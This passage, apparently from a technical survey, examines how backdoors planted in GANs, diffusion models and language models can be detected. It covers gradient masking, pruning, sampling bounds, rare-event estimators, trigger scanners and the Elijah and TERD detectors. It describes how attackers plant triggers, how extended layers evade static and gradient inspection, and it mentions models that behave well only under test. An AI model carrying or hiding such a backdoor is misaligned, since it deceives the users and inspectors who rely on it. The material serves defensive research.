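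Rawat and colleagues also varied the position of the trigger. The from-scratch method worked badly when the trigger was a vector of 100 zeros, the most probable point of the latent distribution. On MNIST the FID rose from about 8 to 278, a loss of quality that would be obvious to any user. Retraining and extending worked about as well as before, both with this trigger and with the distant one whose components all equal 100. The team reports how well the attacks worked for these positions, but not how well the inspections did. The distant trigger might be much harder to find, because a search would have to move so far from an ordinary starting point.

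### Why the search stalled

The explanation that Rawat and colleagues offer is gradient masking, a condition in which the gradients do not lead a search to something that is there to find. They suspect that the separation between original and added units makes the useful gradient vanish. At the layer where the two parts rejoin, the signal is $W h(z) + W^* h^*(z)$, with $h$ coming from the original units and $h^*$ from the added ones. Its derivative is

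$$W \frac{\partial h}{\partial z} + W^* \frac{\partial h^*}{\partial z}.$$

The added units must contribute almost nothing away from the trigger, or ordinary pictures would change. If their contribution is also nearly flat there, the right-hand term is close to zero, and the search follows the clean generator's gradients towards whichever digit looks most like a devil. In the retrained model, the same weights produce both the digits and the devil, so gradients far from the trigger can still carry some information about the devil. Rawat and colleagues suggest that the search was easier on the VAE because a smaller network gives it a smoother surface.

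They did not test this explanation directly, but one further experiment supports it. The search became more effective when they looked for inputs that maximised the signal passing through the added weights, instead of inputs that brought the picture closer to the target. They caution that a real inspector would need to know which weights the planter had added. On these small networks, though, the blocks of zeros might show which ones, so an inspector could use static inspection to find the separated units and then aim the gradient search at them.

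Gradient masking was already familiar from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked by making gradients useless for finding such images. With better search methods, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

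They distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients come from operations with no usable derivative. The searcher runs the model as it is but computes derivatives through a smooth approximation.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model. The searcher averages over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The searcher rewrites the problem in other variables, for which the gradients behave.

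The switch in a computation bypass would shatter the gradient, because its value does not change until the input is exactly right. The extended DCGANs fit the description of vanishing gradients, although Rawat and colleagues propose that the cause is the separation of the units rather than the length of the computation.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking, but two of the most useful do not transfer well to generators. The first is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. With a generator, both methods usually fail because the region around a trigger is so small. The second is that a search fails even with no limit on how far it may change the input. A large enough change can always alter a classifier's answer, so this failure proves that something is wrong with the search. A clean generator may contain no devil, so the search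 can fail even when nothing is wrong with it.

Even for classifiers, the signs are not conclusive. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show by counterexample that a defence can pass the whole checklist even when its apparent strength comes mainly from masked gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes numerical measures of it that require little computation. An inspector would have to adapt these measures from adversarial examples to generators.

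A simpler check is to plot how the quantity the search minimises varies around the current input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used such plots on a defence for image classifiers and found a surface full of spikes, each of which could trap a search. Switching off the defence's random processing made the surface much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. On an extended generator, the plot would more likely look flat or ordinary and give no indication of the trigger's direction.

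### Music and high-resolution faces

Rawat and colleagues then moved to larger models, including WaveGAN, which generates one second of sound as 16,384 numbers. They took a version trained on Bach piano music and made it play a drum for ten chosen latent vectors. The retrained and extended versions reproduced the drum about equally well, but retraining changed the ordinary music far more. The average squared difference from the original model's music was 3,028.9 for the retrained version and 1.4 for the extended version. Trained WaveGANs are freely available, so an inspector who obtained the original could run both models on the same latent vectors and should easily notice the retrained version. This comparison would be much less effective at detecting the extended version.

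The team had trouble with gradients when training through WaveGAN's final filter, which removes unwanted noise. They instead worked out which signal before the filter would produce the drum, and trained towards that. An inspector could do the same in a gradient search. Poor gradients do not by themselves show tampering, because an ordinary component of a clean model, such as this filter, can cause them.

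StyleGAN, which generates faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from 512 random numbers, was the hardest case. Rawat and colleagues used the extension method to make it return a stop sign for one ordinary latent vector, which took less than a day on one graphics processor. Pixel values in ordinary pictures changed by just over 2% on average. The added layer contained 4.7 million parameters, about 18% of the original model's 26.2 million. The team considers this increase substantial but not immediately alarming.

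The weights in the added layer also looked normal. On the small networks, blocks of zeros in the weights had revealed the extended model, but in StyleGAN the planters had replaced only a single step, so there was no run of extended layers to contain them. Rawat and colleagues conclude that gradient search towards a known target seems to be the only way to detect this backdoor. However, they don't report running this search on the tampered StyleGAN, and on the DCGANs it failed on the extended model.

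An inspector who tried it would also have to search only over StyleGAN's original latent vectors for the result to count as evidence. StyleGAN converts each latent vector into an intermediate one and copies that to 18 places in the network that draws the picture. If the copies may differ, the drawing network can produce many images that are not faces, which is how the team obtained the stop sign in the first place. A search that varied the copies separately would therefore find a stop sign in a clean StyleGAN too.

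Static inspection may be more useful here than the team allows, if the inspector knows the published design. In the original StyleGAN, the step that the planters replaced only copies numbers and has no weights. An inspector comparing the architectures would easily see a trained layer with 4.7 million weights in its place. However, the supplier could present the layer as an improvement, and the inspector could not make this comparison for a generator with no published design.

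### Pruning and retraining as precautions

Someone who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to disable it by pruning, which removes parts of a network that seem unnecessary. A known defence for classifiers prunes the units that are least active on clean inputs, because a backdoor may depend on those units. Rawat and colleagues adapted this defence to the MNIST DCGANs. They ran 10,000 ordinary latent vectors through each model, ranked the first-layer units by average activity and silenced them in order, starting with the least active.

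Silencing half of these units changed ordinary digits little, but the trigger no longer produced a clean image of the devil in the from-scratch, retrained and extended models. The extended model returned a digit, and the other two gave a distorted picture. The BAAAN model still produced its target almost unchanged. The team suggests that this model had more capacity than it needed to begin with.

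The method may not work on larger GANs. *Content-Aware GAN Compression* (2021) tested ways of removing 30% of the channels, or groups of units, from each layer of StyleGAN2. The full model had an FID of 4.5, where lower is better. Removing the least active channels raised it to 7.9, compared with 6.2 for removing channels at random. *Self-Supervised GAN Compression* (2020) also found that standard pruning fails on generators for complex tasks. Low-activity units evidently matter for normal pictures in such models, so the case for treating low activity as a sign of a backdoor is also weaker.

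Another precaution is to train a new copy of the generator to imitate the suspect one on ordinary inputs only. These inputs don't include the trigger, so the copy isn't trained to produce the target image. On the MNIST DCGANs, this moved the triggered output far from the target devil, to squared distances of about 980 for the from-scratch model, 1,420 for BAAAN and 2,300 for the retrained and extended models. Copying changed ordinary pictures by 12 to 24 on the same scale, far more than the 0.11 or less caused by planting the backdoor through retraining or extending, although 24 spread over 784 pixels is still a small difference. Rawat and colleagues warn that this kind of training may be impractical for a model as large as StyleGAN.

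### Whether a combination catches every attack

According to the abstract of a talk by the same team, listed by the conference archive InfoconDB, combining static and dynamic inspection is effective against their attacks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also describes inspecting activations as most effective when it is one layer of a defence. On the small networks, the results of Rawat and colleagues largely support combining methods. The computation graph exposes the bypass, gradient search finds the devil in the from-scratch and retrained models, and blocks of zeros reveal the extended ones.

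Gradient search succeeded, however, under the generous assumption that the inspector already had the exact picture of the devil. Brute-force sampling had the same advantage and still failed. Rawat and colleagues describe searches without a known target but give no results for them. If the inspector guessed the wrong devil, the search would look for the output nearest to the guess, which might well be a digit. Comparing general features of the pictures instead of pixels could help, and their definition allows for this, but they did not measure it. Some later methods for diffusion models need no target, and *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes one that infers the trigger from shifts in the network's output.

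The study also reports no false-alarm rate. Each experiment has only one clean baseline, too few to show how often ordinary models contain sparse matrices, silent units or masked gradients. Rawat and colleagues acknowledge this problem for model capacity, since published DCGANs and VAEs differ in size by a factor of ten and nobody can say what counts as too large. They report no detection figures for dynamic inspection comparable to those for sampling and gradient search, so the experiments hardly test that half of the talk's claim.

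The people who planted the harmful behaviour in these experiments were not trying to evade all the inspections at once. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to defeat a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The extended StyleGAN may already be such an attack. Its weights looked normal, and the only inspection left to try was gradient search, which had failed on smaller models extended in the same way.

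The advice in Rawat and colleagues' paper is more cautious than the abstract of the talk. They say that no single defence suits every case, and they insist on white-box access. Despite the poor results of sampling, they recommend doing it extensively and looking closely at unusual outputs. Inspectors who use gradient search should check for masking before they trust a negative result, and operators should protect the random number generator against tampering and seed guessing.

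## Statistical tests on generated samples

Rawat and colleagues recommend sampling extensively, even though in most of their experiments a million samples contained nothing like the target. Whether this is worth the effort depends on what an inspector can conclude when none of the samples look wrong.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a generator gives harmful output with probability $p$ on each ordinary input, and that the inspector draws $n$ inputs independently. The chance that all $n$ outputs are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is below 5% for some value of $p$, a clean sample is good evidence against that value. The largest rate that remains plausible satisfies

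$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent samples contain no harmful output, the rule of three lets the inspector say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful output is below about $3/n$. The 95% means that a model whose true rate exceeds the bound has less than a 5% chance of producing $n$ harmless samples, not that the model has a 95% chance of being clean.

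If a million samples contain no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is three in a million. A service that generates 100 million pictures a day could meet that bound and still produce 300 harmful ones daily. For $n$ clean samples, raising the confidence to 99.9% only increases the bound from $3/n$ to $6.9/n$, but lowering the bound tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many samples.

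The rule holds only if the inspector recognises every harmful output. If a reviewer or an automatic classifier catches only a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, which is six in a million for $s = 0.5$ and a million samples. For some targets $s$ is close to zero. For example, if a generator of anonymised records returns a real person's data, the output looks like any other record, and a reviewer without the original data would accept it.

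The samples must also be independent. A tester who draws 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts has a million answers but only 1,000 independent prompts. If a harmful mode depends on the prompt, the bound on the share of prompts that trigger it is 0.3%, however many answers the tester draws per prompt.

### Why the bound does not carry over to other inputs

The rate $p$ belongs to the model and the input distribution together. Suppose that testers draw inputs from a distribution $P$ and that users later supply inputs from a distribution $Q$. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

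$$\Pr_Q(\text{harm}) \ \leq \ c \cdot \Pr_P(\text{harm}) \ \leq \ \frac{3c}{n},$$

with the same 95% confidence as before. A customer whose users ask certain questions 100 times as often as the testers did can therefore rely only on a bound of three in ten thousand after a million clean samples. If some inputs never occur under $P$ at all, $c$ is infinite and the test gives no bound.

Backdoors exploit this case. Testing Rando and Tramèr's chat model on a million prompts without the word "SUDO" doesn't show how it behaves when a prompt contains it. Likewise, testing the digit generator on a million random latent vectors gives no protection against an attacker who can choose its input vector.

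The problem is worse for language models that act as agents, which read documents, remember earlier sessions and use software tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists triggers that a chat test would not include, such as the name of a connected tool, a particular set of permissions, the content of a retrieved web page, or a state that builds up over several turns. There are too many combinations of these triggers to test them all. The paper concludes that chat tests cannot certify how the same model behaves inside different agent software.

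### Outliers and clusters

The outlier check that Rawat and colleagues describe flags the outputs farthest from any example of normal data. Measuring this distance in raw pixels works poorly, because shifting a digit by two pixels can change the distance more than changing the image's subject would. Inspectors therefore usually compare features computed by another trained network. They also need normal data to set the threshold. A threshold that flags only one normal output in a thousand still produces about a thousand false alarms in a million samples for people to review.

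An inspector without normal data can look for small clusters of outputs far from the rest, but this method requires several harmful outputs, because a single strange picture is only an outlier. To have a 95% chance of collecting at least five harmful outputs, an inspector must draw enough samples to produce about nine on average. That is about three times as many samples as a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires.

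Both checks miss a generator whose outputs all look normal but occur in the wrong proportions, like the one restricted to the digits 0 to 4. An inspector can detect this only by comparing the whole set of samples with a set from another source.

### Comparing a model with a reference

A two-sample test is used to check whether samples from the suspect model could have come from the same distribution as normal data or samples from a reference model. The Fréchet inception distance compares samples in a similar way, but it uses only the means and covariances of their features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough samples and a suitable measure of similarity.

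The measure of similarity is a function $k(x, y)$, called a kernel, that is large when two outputs are alike. For outputs $X, X'$ drawn independently from one model and $Y, Y'$ from the other,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y).$$

If the models have the same distribution, outputs from different models resemble each other as much as outputs from the same model do, so the expression is zero. With some kernels, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the distributions are the same.

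Two finite collections of samples usually differ by chance even when the models are identical, so the inspector needs to know how large a discrepancy chance alone is likely to produce. A permutation test estimates this by mixing the two collections, splitting them again at random and recalculating the discrepancy, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the original one, the inspector concludes that the models differ.

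Two-sample tests are good at finding slight changes that affect many outputs, but bad at finding rare ones. Suppose that a tampered model gives normal output most of the time and target output with probability $\varepsilon$. The squared discrepancy between this model and a clean one is then

$$\varepsilon^2 \cdot \text{MMD}^2(\text{normal}, \text{target}),$$

while the random error in the estimate shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. The inspector therefore needs a number of samples on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. If one output in a thousand shows a devil, that means something like a million samples from each model, depending on the kernel. An inspector who would recognise a devil on sight needs about 3,000.

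The same test works for text if the kernel compares strings, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The inspector sends the same prompts to both language models, samples several answers to each, and measures the discrepancy for each prompt. This only requires querying the models, so a customer can check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. Someone with access to the models' token probabilities can compare those directly and avoid sampling noise.

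A difference need not indicate tampering, because another sampling temperature, a hidden instruction from the provider, rounded weights or legitimate fine-tuning will also change the distribution. Agreement is weak evidence against tampering, because a well-made backdoor leaves the answers to ordinary prompts almost unchanged. For GANs such as WaveGAN, comparing the two models' outputs for identical latent vectors is more sensitive than comparing two random collections of samples.

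### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

When a behaviour occurs at a rate below about $1/n$, the rate estimated from $n$ direct samples is almost always zero, so direct sampling cannot distinguish one in ten billion from one in a hundred billion billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether other methods could do better with the same amount of computation.

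They needed a task whose right answer they could find by brute force. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top prediction when the input was random. The inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. For each distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model to measure the true rates, and generally picked 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use roughly 65,000 runs of the model per token, too few for direct sampling to find anything in most cases.

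Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output common and then corrects for the change. If an input has probability $P(x)$ under the original distribution and $R(x)$ under the new one, each hit (a sample that produces the rare output) counts as $P(x)/R(x)$. For example, if the new distribution makes the relevant inputs 100,000 times as likely and one sample in ten is a hit, each hit counts as 1/100,000, and the output's estimated probability under the original distribution is one in a million.

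The difficulty is finding a suitable distribution. Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), still draws the token at each position independently. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely to be drawn, and updates its estimates after every batch.

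ITGIS cannot represent combinations of tokens, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens are equal. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it uses gradients to propose a promising replacement for one token, a method adapted from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on inputs with a high target logit.

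The other two methods do not involve searching for an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and uses it to estimate how often the gap would be zero, which is when the target has the highest logit.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works on the activations just before the model computes its logits:

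1. Record the activations for about 65,000 random inputs and rescale them so that their components are uncorrelated.
2. Split each activation into two parts, one along a direction chosen to favour the target and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations.
4. Count the share of these for which the target would be the top prediction.

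If both parts contribute equally to a rare output with probability $p$, QLD needs about $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples instead of $1/p$. For a rate of one in a billion, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If only one part matters, QLD has no advantage over direct sampling. QLD also assumes the two parts are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true rate $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

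$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. Because a zero estimate would cost infinitely much, they first passed each method's results through a fitted correction curve. The baseline is the best constant guess, which is what direct sampling amounts to at these rates. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions.

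| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. But a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would have a loss of only 1.4. Results also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for one kind of prompt and 2.30 for CamelCase code.

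Importance sampling has a serious weakness as a way to look for backdoors, because it has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is at least as hard as searching for the trigger. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolating from activations. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random.

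Extrapolation may miss backdoors because it assumes that activations on ordinary inputs contain information about the rare case. If an attacker has added units that stay inactive until the trigger appears, as in the extended generators of Rawat and colleagues, ordinary activations may contain almost no information about them.

Wu and Hilton also suggest a way to test for a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. The inspector would define an input distribution that gives every input the model might meet in use a nonzero probability, then estimate the rate of catastrophic output. The inspector would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. Their methods are still far from this, because they apply only to inputs with independently drawn tokens and to outputs of a single token, whereas a harmful plan or sabotaged code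 is much longer.

### Splitting a rare event into levels

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions and got a different ranking. They object to the earlier study's correction curve because fitting it requires the true rates, which someone testing a real model does not have. Without the curve, both importance sampling methods often return zero for the rarest tokens because they find no input that produces them. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of every input, which is unknown for real prompts. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to QLD's independence assumption.

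Their replacement for the Itakura–Saito loss is the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat{p}$ it is

$$p^{\,\alpha - 2 - \gamma} \int_{p}^{\hat{p}} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}} \, dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high, and larger values penalize underestimates more. At $\alpha = 2$, with $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ both zero, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss. A positive $\gamma$ gives extra weight to the rarest events. The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a method cannot improve its expected score by reporting something other than its actual estimate.

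They also propose a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Let $s$ be the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so that the target wins when $s$ reaches zero. For rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, and with $L_0 = -\infty$,

$$\Pr(s \geq 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1}).$$

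The procedure starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs:

1. Compute $s$ for each activation and set the threshold so that the best 40% pass.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. The steps follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the copies do not drift too far from what the model normally computes.
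4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed.

Each level keeps 40%, so about 23 levels are enough to reach one in a billion. The next table gives average SPB losses with $\gamma = 0$. Losses for different values of $\alpha$ are not comparable.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
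| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The two importance sampling methods, which had done best in 2024, came last. Much of the difference comes from the loss's heavy penalty for zero estimates. At $\alpha = 2$ and the $\varepsilon$ used here, a zero estimate for a one-in-a-million event gives a loss of about three million, so a modest share of failed searches is enough to produce averages this large. QLD also benefited because Parulekar and Liu found and fixed a bug in its published code.

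GA-AMLS performs better than QLD, or about as well, when both kinds of error are penalised equally. QLD performs better when underestimates are penalised more, because its tendency to overestimate then provides a safety margin. Underestimates are usually the more serious error for an inspector looking for dangerous behaviour, and Parulekar and Liu suggest values of $\alpha$ between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD.

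Neither method is precise. The standard deviation of the error across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of five to more than a thousand) for GA-AMLS, depending on the model and distribution, and from 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Repeating the runs changed the estimates little, so averaging over more runs would not help. The true rates are also uncertain, because at a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, a relative error of roughly 48%.

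The distribution that GA-AMLS fits also treats the rescaled components of an activation as independent, although it allows for heavier tails than a normal distribution. The method can also reach activations that no actual text produces, in which case it counts failures that could never happen. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Nobody has tested the method on models with more than four layers.

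Researchers have begun to study longer outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The method alters the model's activations to create a less safe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate the rate for the original. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original directly, but the inspector must already have a prompt to test.

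### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. According to Parulekar and Liu, their method starts from the elicitation probability of each query, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that query once. The method then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries.

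A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries for one specific harmful answer. The developer can calculate the probability of the whole answer without sampling, by multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive tokens. The highest elicitation probability is $10^{-5}$, the tenth highest $10^{-7}$ and the hundredth highest $10^{-9}$. In this example, queries that are ten times rarer are a hundred times more likely to elicit the harmful answer.

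If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the harmful answer with a probability of about $10^{-3}$, and the worst of 100,000 with a probability of about 0.1. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would have had about one chance in 60,000 of revealing the harmful answer. Across 100,000 queries, the expected number of harmful answers would be about 0.16. That is a ten-thousandfold increase in risk for a hundredfold increase in queries, so assuming a constant rate would have underestimated the expected number by a factor of 100.

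Extreme value theory justifies extending the pattern because, under fairly broad conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of a few known distributions. The forecast still depends on users' queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. The pattern also can't continue indefinitely, since no probability can exceed one.

The method is less reliable for backdoors than for ordinary failures. Prompts with a trigger form a separate group with elicitation probabilities near one, and the probabilities of other prompts need not rise smoothly towards them. If the test contains no prompt with the trigger, the fitted curve cannot be expected to predict the jump. The method might still work for some backdoors, because Microsoft observed that parts of a trigger often work. A prompt that happens to contain a fragment might therefore have a raised probability and be among the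 highest values.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that GA-AMLS could supply accurate elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. The method would first need adapting, because it measures how often random inputs lead to a fixed top prediction, whereas an elicitation probability concerns random answers to a fixed input.

### Sampling what the model has memorised

The tests so far draw inputs from some ordinary distribution, in which a trigger may hardly ever occur. Language models offer another source of candidate triggers because they can reproduce parts of their training data. If someone planted a backdoor by poisoning that data, the poisoned examples contain the trigger, so an inspector can sample text from the model without a prompt and hope that one of those examples appears in the output.

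In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a scanner they built on this idea. According to a summary by Haselhorst and colleagues, the scanner first samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, to collect possible fragments of poisoned examples. It then scores candidate triggers by changes in the model's output distribution and characteristic patterns in its attention heads. Both are reasonable signs to check, because a trigger has to override the effect of the rest of the prompt. The scanner outputs a reconstructed trigger that the inspector can try out.

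The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the target in advance, and it only has to run the model, not train it. Since partial triggers often work, a leaked fragment may be enough. However, Haselhorst and colleagues point out that the model must have memorised the poisoned examples, and that the backdoor must have come from poisoned data, since someone who edits the weights directly leaves no examples for the model to leak.

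They also tested the first step on one of their own models, which responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. They drew 512 free generations of 30 tokens each and had another language model mark those that were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one was marked, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". It would not have set off the backdoor, because it lacked the obsessive tone.

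About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and about as many were near misses. If free generation had reproduced those examples in proportion, 512 samples would have included around 25 of each. One possible explanation for the shortfall is that fine-tuning often trains a model only on the answers, so it gets little training in writing the prompts. The trigger was also a tone of voice, which should be harder to memorise than a fixed phrase because every example expresses it differently. The result is therefore evidence against the method for triggers of this kind, but it is weaker evidence for fixed phrases, and it does not test the scanner's later steps.

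The count is also too small to measure a rate, since one hit in 512 is compatible with anything from about 0.005% to 1.1%. Even a clean model might occasionally write a question about Harry Potter. An inspector who didn't know about the backdoor would have had no reason to single out this question.

The model's activations can provide a second source of evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 generations by how far these activations differed from those of a reference model trained to match the model on harmless prompts. The Harry Potter question came second, behind a number and ahead of a piece of arithmetic. The researchers suggest generating many more texts and ranking them this way, but have not yet studied this systematically because free generation takes much more compute than scoring existing prompts.

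## Gradient search in diffusion and language models

Rawat and colleagues used gradient search to recover the planted picture from most of the small generators they had tampered with, but they gave the search the exact picture to look for. Inspectors rarely have that picture, though they can often do without it for diffusion models. The usual ways of planting a backdoor in these models change how the network treats its starting noise, and a search can look for that change directly.

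### How a trigger shifts the starting noise

To make a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a diffusion model starts from 3,072 random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. In one common type of backdoor, the trigger is a fixed pattern with the same dimensions, such as a white square or a small stop sign, and the attacker adds it to the noise. If $r$ is the trigger, the starting noise follows $\mathcal{N}(r, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, which gives it a different mean but the same spread.

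Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, showed that three published attacks, BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, share one form. The attacks add the trigger to the mixture of picture $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ on which the network trains at each step $t$:

$$x_t = a(t)\,x_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon + c(t)\,r.$$

Here $x_0$ is the target, and $c(t)$ rises from 0 to 1. When the trained network starts from triggered noise, it removes a little of the trigger at each step and builds up the target.

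Suppose the trigger adds 1 to the noise in a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, in each of the three colour channels. This changes 588 numbers by one standard deviation each, which is hard to notice in any single number. But along the direction of the trigger, the changes add up to $\sqrt{588}$, or about 24 standard deviations. Random noise practically never goes that far in this direction, so sampling will not find the trigger. For the same reason, anyone who knows the trigger can tell triggered noise from ordinary noise almost without error.

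### Elijah

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built the first detector that uses this shift. Let $M(x, T)$ be the noise that the network predicts in the first denoising step. For ordinary noise, the predictions average out to about zero. For triggered noise in a backdoored model, the average moves in the direction of the trigger. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

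$$\left\| \, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,[M(\epsilon + \tau, T)] - \lambda \tau \, \right\|.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the share of the trigger that appears in the prediction. An and colleagues set it to 0.5 because that value gave the best detection on a subset of their models. The search needs white-box access but no pictures. It uses only the first denoising step, which avoids computing gradients through up to a thousand steps.

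The search returns some pattern for a clean model too. A pattern of zeros would satisfy the objective almost perfectly in any model, so the outcome depends partly on the starting point, for which Elijah draws random numbers between 0 and 1. To decide whether the recovered pattern is a trigger, Elijah adds it to fresh noise, generates 16 pictures and computes two features:

- The uniformity score is the average distance between two of the pictures. It is low when the pictures are alike.
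- The total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. It is high when the pictures are noisy.

In a backdoored model, the 16 pictures should all show the target, so both numbers are low. In a clean model, the pattern usually pushes the noise outside the range used in training, and the pictures are varied and of poor quality.

The decision rule depends on which models the inspector has for comparison. If the inspector has both clean models and models backdoored by a different attack, they train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the two features. If they have only clean models, they set a threshold that 5% of those models fall below and flag any model that scores lower.

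An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models from three families of diffusion model, with 13 samplers (procedures for removing the noise) and all three attacks. The random forest correctly classified 98% to 100% of the models in every combination of attack and family. Thresholds set on clean models did nearly as well, and their lowest accuracy was 92%.

The recovered pattern usually differed from the planted trigger, although it produced the same target. This difference matters for repair but not for detection. When An and colleagues retrained a model to ignore the recovered pattern, the planted trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. Adding ordinary training removed the backdoor more thoroughly, and pictures generated by the backdoored model worked as well for this training as real ones. Anyone who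 repairs a model in this way should therefore repeat the search afterwards.

They also tried to evade their own detector by suppressing the shift in the first denoising step or by starting it one step later. Neither attempt produced a working backdoor, because the attack only works if the shift is present at every step of the chain.

### Later methods and the fate of the high scores

Mo and colleagues objected that Elijah assumes a fixed relation between the trigger and the network's prediction, while this relation differs from attack to attack. Their method, TERD, cancels the unknown part by comparing two noises, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, with the same candidate trigger. It minimises

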